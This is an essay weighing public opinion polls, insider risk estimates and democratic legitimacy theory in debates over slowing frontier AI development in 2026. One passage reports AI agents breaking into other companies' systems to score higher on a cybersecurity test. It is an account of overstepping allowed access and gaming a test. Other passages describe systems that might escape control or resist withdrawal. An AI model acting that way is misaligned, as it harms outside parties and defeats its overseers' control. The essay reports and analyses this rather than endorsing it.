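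Company leaders have gone further than the statement. At the World Economic Forum in January, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted countries could agree on it, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. He added that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

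In September, Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. The phrase "for much longer" allows for scaling at maximum speed now and doesn't give a date for stopping.

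### Calling for a slowdown while automating research

The same companies are trying to automate AI research, even though they say this could get out of control. For *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI is good enough at AI research to design a more capable successor, which then does the same, and so on. Field found that making AI better at programming and AI research was increasingly a top priority at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers there worried more about automating their own job than any other.

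The usual explanation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the first company.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

If a company's rival slows down, the company gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If the rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, when they could have had 3 by both slowing down. A chief executive in this position can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

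But this only works if winning the race is worth more than a joint slowdown. Someone who thought that racing would probably kill everyone, including the winner, wouldn't give winning a 4. If they gave it a 2, the company would slow down as long as it trusted its rival to do the same, and the main obstacle would be checking that the rival had. So we can't tell just from a company's decision to keep racing whether it thinks the danger is real but modest, doesn't trust its rivals, or believes that dropping out would leave the danger unchanged and put somebody less careful in the lead.

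Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Companies may also be calling for a slowdown out of self-interest, since a company that is ahead would benefit if everyone stopped where they were. The EconoTimes article raises the possibility that the slowdown is a "strategic retreat".

That suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't fit all the evidence. Several rivals have supported pacing, and they can't all be protecting a lead over one another, though they could be protecting a joint lead over everyone else. Amodei had favoured a slower pace at Davos eight months before his September appeal, so he didn't invent the position when it became convenient. The pause after the OpenAI breach is more persuasive than any statement, because a company gives something up when it halts training. However,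 OpenAI paused after the damage was done, and it didn't need its rivals' agreement to do so.

### Do they disagree about the facts?

Polls offer weak evidence that Americans are more pessimistic than AI researchers about losing control of AI. In an October 2025 poll, 63% of Americans thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, while the median researcher in 2023 gave human extinction or permanent disempowerment a 5% chance. But these are different events, and Americans in that poll called nearly every prediction likely.

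Some insiders have become far more alarmed than the typical researcher. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams, although he considers the risk from present models low. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). He joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee that same week (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

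The insiders differ from the public less in how likely they think the risk is than in how seriously they take it. Hubinger's estimate is a little over 10%, so a poll that offered only "likely" and "unlikely" might well count him among the unworried. Jain's poll suggested that most voters who call extinction likely don't treat it as an emergency.

They also think it could happen sooner. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) to forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long each task takes a human expert. They predicted when an AI would succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, and how long the tasks would be at the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours in April. The medians are in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update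 Their AI Timelines*.

| Group | Task length by the end of 2026 | Eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| AI experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

All three groups expected nearly the same progress by December but differed about what would follow. The public's forecast of 3 hours implies that task length doubles every eight months or slightly longer. At that rate, it would reach the 8-hour target about a year later, around the end of 2027, which is ten years before the date the public gave. Either people expected progress to slow sharply or, more plausibly, they didn't work out what steady doubling leads to. The experts' two answers are also slightly inconsistent, but only by about two years.

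This difference matters for control because a person who expects ten more years will see less urgency than one who expects two. In September, AI pioneers and executives warned that people might lose the chance to act if AI began improving itself (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). Most members of the public aren't thinking about AI improving itself when they tell pollsters that AI worries them. More of them fear people who misuse AI than fear autonomous agents, and many think first of their jobs.

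The factual gap could shrink without anyone changing their values. If AI completes day-long tasks well before 2037, the public will presumably move its forecasts earlier. If AI automates much of its own development for several years and nobody loses control of it, Christiano and Hubinger should become less worried.

### Do they want different things?

Sixty-seven percent of Americans view an AI-run future negatively. Nobody appears to have asked a large sample of AI researchers the same question, so the gap between researchers and the public is much harder to measure here than on questions of fact. Teslo's estimate of support for handing control to AI covers only the AI safety community, which is a small part of the field.

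The limited evidence suggests that most researchers don't want AI in charge either. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, autonomy and political rights were among the things researchers and the public were least willing to grant AI, even when asked to assume it had feelings. The public may therefore disagree about an AI-run world mainly with a minority of insiders, though that minority could include some very influential people.

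The evidence is clearer that researchers and the public disagree about how much risk is worth taking. They made similar forecasts about AI with subjective experience, but researchers were much more willing to let developers build it. This is to be expected, since people choose a career in AI partly because they think building AI is worthwhile. Researchers may also see losses from not building it that others don't, such as an unanswered scientific question or a delayed cure.

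Values could also explain why some of the people most frightened of AI keep working on it. Someone who expects AI to end most diseases if it goes well may accept a risk that his neighbour would refuse, even if both put that risk at 10%, and better forecasts wouldn't settle their disagreement.

### Who gains?

Employees of AI companies are also likely to benefit more financially from AI than much of the public, especially if they own shares. Many of the people who would lose their jobs to AI own none. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, 68% of experts expected the productivity gains from AI to go mainly to rich countries or a small number of private actors. One person quoted in Briefly's summary of the Pew report thought that replacing people with technology always affects "underrepresented groups first".

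This may explain some of the 39-point gap in Pew's survey over whether AI will be good for the country. Pew asked about the United States as a whole, but people often judge the country's prospects by their own. An engineer whose salary has doubled and an illustrator who has lost half her clients could agree about what AI can do and still give opposite answers.

Extinction is different, because the engineer would die too. She has no selfish reason to want that risk, but she can have one to keep working despite it. If she resigns, she loses her salary and barely lowers the risk, since the company will hire someone else. Her position resembles that of a chatbot user who wants stricter rules but keeps using the chatbot, though the engineer would lose much more by stopping.

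Interests affect the public's answers as well. A slowdown would immediately cost AI companies and their staff a lot of money, while the harm to most other people would be hard to notice, such as a medical treatment arriving a few years late. It is easier to tell a pollster that companies should stop when somebody else would bear most of the losses.

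## What should the gaps mean for who may decide about AI?

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, while the largest AI companies are trying to automate their own research, which would speed up AI development. The polls don't settle whether this is legitimate, meaning whether the companies are entitled to do it. Popularity alone doesn't make a decision legitimate or illegitimate. Acquitting an innocent man is rightful even if his whole town wants him in prison. Political scientists have worked out tests for legitimacy partly by arguing about the European Union, whose voters can't directly elect its government.

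### Consent, results and procedure

In 1970 the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the people's participation, mainly in elections, and from a government that responds to their demands. Output legitimacy comes from laws that solve problems for the people. Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, relates these to Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people, and adds a third source, throughput legitimacy. It depends on whether the process that turns demands into laws works well, holds decision-makers accountable, is visible to outsiders, and is open to all the groups with an interest.

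In Schmidt's account, good results can make up for weak participation, and participation can make up for mediocre results. A fair procedure would probably not make the public accept a lack of either, but a corrupt or biased one discredits even a popular policy that works.

If lawmakers fail to restrict a kind of AI development, that is a poor sign that voters have consented to it. Suppose a company plans to train a system that the company itself says may escape human control. Nobody outside the company has agreed to this. The company could argue that voters have agreed indirectly, because their elected legislature left it free to train what it likes. That would be a good argument if the legislature had considered the risk and accepted it. In the United States, however, lawmakers agree that AI needs more guardrails, but even narrow attempts at rules have fallen apart over the years, according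 to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

If the system cures diseases and never escapes, the company will look good, but success won't show that it had the right to take the risk. A man who bets his neighbours' savings on a horse has no right to do so, even if he wins. Nobody can know the outcome when training starts, and if it is bad enough, nobody will be left to judge. Before training, the most anyone can ask is whether the company has good reason to expect success. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, doubts that any company does. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute's letter of 29 November to the prime minister, in which it said there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

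Procedure is the area where the company could do most by itself. It could publish its estimate of the risk and let outside experts inspect the system. By Schmidt's standard, publishing the estimate would provide transparency but not accountability, which also requires a specific body to scrutinise the decision. That body would be more credible if it could halt the training and if the company hadn't picked its members.

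### Why the public should have a say

One argument for giving the public a say in AI starts from the premise that nobody may expose others to a grave risk without giving them some say in it. Its other premises are that training a system that may escape control exposes everyone to such a risk, and that people can't avoid that risk by refusing to use the product. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, describes the underlying intuition that people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can hardly control.

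The first premise needs some care, because drivers expose pedestrians to a risk of death every day without asking them. People tolerate this because the risk from any one car is tiny, most of them benefit from driving, and elected governments set the speed limits. A company that puts the chance of human extinction at even one in a thousand can't call its risk tiny, since with 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 8 million deaths. The comparison with driving also shows that people can have a say without each having a veto. If everyone had to consent, one person could stop any project, including a vaccination campaign. The argument supports giving the public a role in setting the rules.

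A second argument is about who belongs to the public. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) describes the principle that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), the philosopher Robert Goodin uses this principle to question why electorates are defined by territory. He argues that voting with one's neighbours once made sense because people dealt with their neighbours more often, more deeply, more predictably and on more matters than with anyone else. In his view, physical closeness mattered only as a proxy for such dealings. Now that states can change the lives of people far away, he thinks those people should have a vote too, at least on the kinds of law that systematically affect them.

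A superintelligent system that escaped from a laboratory in California could affect a farmer in Kenya as much as a Californian. The farmer doesn't have to obey most American laws, so a narrower principle that gives a vote only to people subject to a law might exclude her. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties in that principle and suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle.

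In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby ask whether people with more at stake should have more votes. Weighting votes by stakes would make little difference for extinction, because everyone alive would die. It would matter more for job loss, where an illustrator may have more to lose than a plumber. One proposal they discuss gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. A large majority that mildly favours caution could then lose if its members put their votes on the cost of living while AI companies' employees put most of theirs on AI.

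A third argument is that irreversible choices need broader agreement than ordinary ones. When 51% of a city's voters introduce a charge for driving into the centre, the other 49% can campaign to abolish it at the next election. People accept losing a vote partly because they have that chance. An irreversible decision would take it away from the losers and from everyone born later. Many constitutions require more than a simple majority for an amendment, even though a later generation can repeal it.

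This argument works only if one option is much harder to undo than the other. Building a superintelligence that escapes control is about as irreversible as a decision can be, whereas a country that waits can still build one later. Waiting can also do permanent harm. If AI would have cured a cancer in 2030 and a slowdown postpones the cure to 2035, people will die of that cancer in between, though their survivors can still change the policy. This difference is a reason to require more than a bare majority for building such a system, but not for delaying it.

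### Facts, values and interests

Many people know little about AI, and many of them think ChatGPT can only do what humans tell it to do. A critic might argue that people who know so little shouldn't decide anything about AI. How much their ignorance matters depends on whether the public and the specialists disagree about facts, values or interests.

On questions of fact, such as how likely a system is to escape, specialists should carry more weight, because large numbers of people don't reliably make up for ignorance. A theorem published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 shows why. Suppose 1,001 people each have a 55% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. If each person's chance is only 45%, the majority will be wrong about 99.9% of the time. People's mistakes about AI also aren't independent,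 since they watch the same films and read the same news.

But specialists deserve this extra weight only if they are right more often. Nobody has a track record of predicting what superintelligence will do, and researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary widely.

How much risk is worth taking is a question of value. Building an AI system is acceptable only if the chance that it escapes control is lower than the highest chance people would accept in return for its benefits. Engineers may know more than anyone else about the first number, but training in machine learning doesn't teach them the second, just as knowing how a bridge might fail doesn't tell an engineer how much a town should spend on making it safer. The public could decide how much risk to accept without understanding neural networks. If specialists put the chance of escape at 5% and the public would accept at most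 0.1%, a company shouldn't build the system.

The two halves overlap, because what people would accept depends on how large the benefits are. That is partly a factual question, so somebody has to inform them. Ordinary polls, which mostly ask how concerned people are, also don't measure t.

When people disagree because they stand to gain or lose different things, neither side's preference deserves extra weight. A judge who owns shares in a company doesn't hear cases about it, however good a lawyer she is. By the same rule, AI companies could give evidence about their systems but shouldn't decide whether the risk is acceptable. This is harder to arrange than in court because many of the people who know most about p work for the companies.

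### When the majority is wrong

Majorities have supported segregated schools and laws against homosexuality, and a future majority could want the police to use AI to watch a religious minority. A majority could also vote away its own power, which is plausible given that 41% of US voters under 40 have backed giving AI authority over most public policy.

Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that an ideal world would need no limit on who gets a vote, but that the logic of democracy would still limit what people may vote on. A permanent transfer of power to AI seems a good candidate for such a limit, because no later majority could reverse it.

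Majorities can be wrong, which is a good reason to have courts and constitutional rights. It isn't a good reason to leave the decision to companies, whose boards can also be wrong and are harder for the public to remove. People with diseases that AI might help to cure would probably be the minority with the strongest complaint about a slowdown. A rule that covered only the most powerful general systems could exempt narrow medical tools, though these patients might still be worse off if the general systems would have found cures sooner.

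### People whom the polls leave out

Most polls on human control ask only Americans, and people elsewhere may have different interests. *the perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which the United States and China build superintelligence and use force to stop other countries from doing the same. The post argues that this would be worse than the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, because other nations would lose the means of invention, not just a means of destruction. Americans might support this by a large margin, but Fung and Gray point out that a democracy based on territory gives outsiders affected by its decisions no democratic way to protect their interests. That is a reason to poll and consult more people, and it hardly supports letting a company decide without consulting anyone.

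People who don't exist yet can't answer a survey, although an irreversible decision could affect them more than anyone. Living voters can act as their trustees, as parents do for small children. Many seem willing to, since they count a duty to future generations among the main reasons extinction would be bad. But trustees can guess wrong about what future people would want. Future people might wish their ancestors had been more careful, or had cured ageing a century earlier.

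AI systems may one day have interests as well. If a system could suffer, decisions about how people use it would affect it, and a simple version of the all-affected principle would give it a say. Giving it a vote would be dangerous, because its owner could make a million copies to win elections. People could instead protect its interests without giving it a vote, as they do for children. But a system that nobody has trained yet has no interests to protect, so it has no claim to a say in whether it should exist.

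### A rival who doesn't stop

President Trump objects that restraint at home would make the United States lose its lead over China. ABC11 reports that he also thought winning the race would help address the risks. His argument assumes that China would carry on if America slowed down, and that falling behind would be worse than the dangers of moving fast.

This argument is most convincing if the main danger is misuse. Someone who fears what the Chinese government would do with powerful AI has a reason to want America ahead. It is much less convincing if the main danger is loss of control, because a system that nobody can control wouldn't serve the country that built it, and racing would bring it sooner. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his concerns about AI, said it should be easy to agree with China on slowing down together, since developers there face the same problems. Calling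 it easy seems optimistic, because each side would have to check that the other had slowed down.

Even if Trump is right about China, it doesn't follow that the public should have no say. Voters can consider the rivalry for themselves, and in April 2026 most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A president who thinks they are mistaken can try to persuade them.

### What would count as "strong public buy-in"?

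The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, makes public consent a condition for building superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition that governments shouldn't lift until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably" (full text in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. There were 32,214 of them when Mowshowitz explained, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, why he had signed.

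The two conditions roughly follow the distinction between facts and values. Scientists would judge whether people could build superintelligence safely, and the public would judge whether it wanted them to. Even if every scientist agreed that a system was controllable, people could still not want to live in a world transformed by it.

The text doesn't define strong buy-in or specify who would measure it. The obvious measure is a majority in a poll, but support for slowing or stopping AI differed by 22 points between two polls taken about a week apart. Anyone who wanted to lift the ban could pick the more favorable wording. A high threshold might be nearly impossible to meet, since 30% of Americans told the institute's pollster that nobody should ever build superhuman AI. If none of them changed their minds, a two-thirds majority would require support from about 95% of everyone else.

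The institute's poll also provides less support for the second condition than its publicity suggests. The 64% who supported a ban or a delay chose answers that didn't mention public consent, so nobody knows how many of them would insist on it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He included as opponents of a race even people who would have left superintelligence's development to the normal course of business.

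Companies could also try to create buy-in. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the Statement, remembers hearing at the company that it had to "sell the public on AGI" or people would get angry and not let the company build it. If the law required public approval, companies would have even more reason to advertise. Approval would mean more if people gave it after hearing from critics, and if it lasted for several years across several countries. Neither the companies nor the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against them, would be a suitable judge of whether it met those conditions.

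The policy writer Dean Ball raised a more basic objection, that any workable version of the ban would be much less appealing to sign. In Mowshowitz's account of the dispute, Ball thinks enforcement would require a global organisation with practically unchecked power. If Ball is right, the ban would have a serious procedural problem, because on Schmidt's account even a popular body loses legitimacy if it is oppressive and unaccountable. Tegmark replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, which is true, because an inspector can see a child in a factory, but a data centre training a dangerous system may look much like one that streams films.

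Still, people can reasonably agree on a goal before they agree on how to enforce it. Ball's objection shows that the Statement is far from being a law, but not that every way of enforcing it would be worse than letting a company build superintelligence as soon as it can.

It makes sense to ask for more agreement about a technology when a mistake could be final. One reader asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's conditions. Probably none has, but the makers of mobile phones didn't warn that phones might cause human extinction, as some AI developers have about AI.

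### What governments did in 2026

Governments can respond to public opinion by doing what people want or by explaining why they won't. They can also just repeat people's words. One way to tell which they are doing is to ask who would have to act differently, and what would happen if they didn't.

Trump openly refused a slowdown. Part of his explanation rested on a factual claim that unnamed "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". Winning an election gives him no special authority on whether those things will happen, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed with him. The rest was a judgement about how much America's lead is worth, and voters elect presidents to make such judgements.

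Republican voters are divided. In three of the four polls that Hendrix breaks down by party, between 54% and 59% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. In the fourth, which asked what companies should do, only 41% of Republicans wanted them to slow down or stop, compared with 68% of Democrats. So Trump's refusal goes against what most Americans want, but perhaps not against what most Republicans want.

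Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the U.S. administration is discussing with China the kind of limits that the president rejected in public. Quiet talks might make people safer, but they would do little to secure the public's consent, because voters can't reward or punish a policy they haven't heard of.

Xi Jinping used language much closer to the public's. In the Chinese government's account of his September visit to Washington, he said AI should be "always under human control" (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). During the visit, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The channel is the most concrete of these measures, because it could help if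 a dangerous system escaped in one country and spread to the other.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump opposed global AI rules and Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

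Most Americans also want humans to be more than "involved". In Morning Consult's poll, 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. A soldier who enters the coordinates of an area and lets the AI choose whom to kill there is involved but doesn't make the final decision.

Xi's phrase also doesn't specify which humans would be in control, so an AI that obeyed the Chinese Communist Party perfectly would satisfy it. China doesn't hold competitive national elections, so its government can't claim the kind of consent Scharpf meant, though it could still protect people from a dangerous system.

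Britain's proposal is more detailed. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
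- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Several of these guardrails match what people tell pollsters, especially the demand for independent checks. The first would be very strict if governments enforced it literally. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they would work on more capable systems. Companies might therefore have to stop building such systems until somebody found better methods. But the announcement includes no penalty for a company that fails to meet a guardrail. It includes a request for companies to be transparent and an offer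 of the institute's help in evaluating their models.

Burnham appealed to public consent when he said elected governments "serving the public" must shape AI's future. His announcement describes conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies but no plan to consult citizens. Under the Compact, people would receive information and feel confident, but nobody would ask them how much risk to accept or how fast AI should develop. In a September poll, more Britons wanted to slow AI down than wanted more powerful models, but the guardrails don't address pace. The Compact therefore partly responds to public opinion, and its value depends on what the G20 countries agree to enforce.

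Finland and Norway led 22 countries in adopting a declaration in September that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but called for practical measures. He wanted governments to license AI systems before companies develop or release them, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. We can't assume that the public supports all of these measures, but they would force companies to change their behavior if they became law. Even a country without an AI industry could close its market, which is one of the few ways affected outsiders can put pressure on a company in California.

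### Ways to give the public a say

Elections give people real power over governments, but a voter can't choose one party's AI policy and another party's tax policy. Few Americans vote on the basis of AI, so the result of the November midterms was at best weak evidence of what voters want on AI. That could change if the parties offered clearly different policies. In September, Barack Obama advised Democrats to campaign on a plan for AI safety and jobs, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for slowing development. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted "some guardrails" without losing the lead over China. Neither Jeffries nor Johnson gave concrete steps. A clearer choice would help voters, but it might turn a widely shared wish for human control into a partisan one.

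A referendum puts a single question to all voters. In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up a nuclear power station that their government had already built at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted no, and the plant never opened. Voters can stop an expensive technology even after it has been built. But a result that close could easily have gone the other way with a slightly different question, and it didn't bind neighbouring countries that ran reactors. The United States has no national referendums, but California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, lets citizens put proposed laws to a statewide vote.

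Citizens' assemblies make up for a weakness of referendums, because members hear the evidence and argue about it before they decide. They would be well suited to discussing how much risk is acceptable, which ordinary polls don't measure. But forty or sixty people can't consent on behalf of a country, and governments have been free to ignore assemblies. Ireland combined the two methods on abortion. An assembly studied the subject and made recommendations, and then the whole electorate voted in 2018. A country could do the same with superintelligence, and perhaps ask the assembly to help write the referendum question.

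Independent regulators have the expertise and staff to inspect a system before a company releases it, as medicines agencies do with drugs. Most people support independent safety standards, but regulators have the weakest claim to public consent because nobody elects them, and they may become too friendly with the industry they regulate. An elected legislature could reduce the consent problem by setting the acceptable risk itself and leaving the regulator to judge whether a system meets it. Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, although its commissioners, not voters or Congress, chose that number.

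An AI regulator might also have to act earlier than a medicines agency does. A drug company can withdraw a harmful pill after it goes on sale, but an AI system that had escaped control might resist being withdrawn. The regulator would therefore need the authority to refuse permission before training began, when it would know least about what the system could do.
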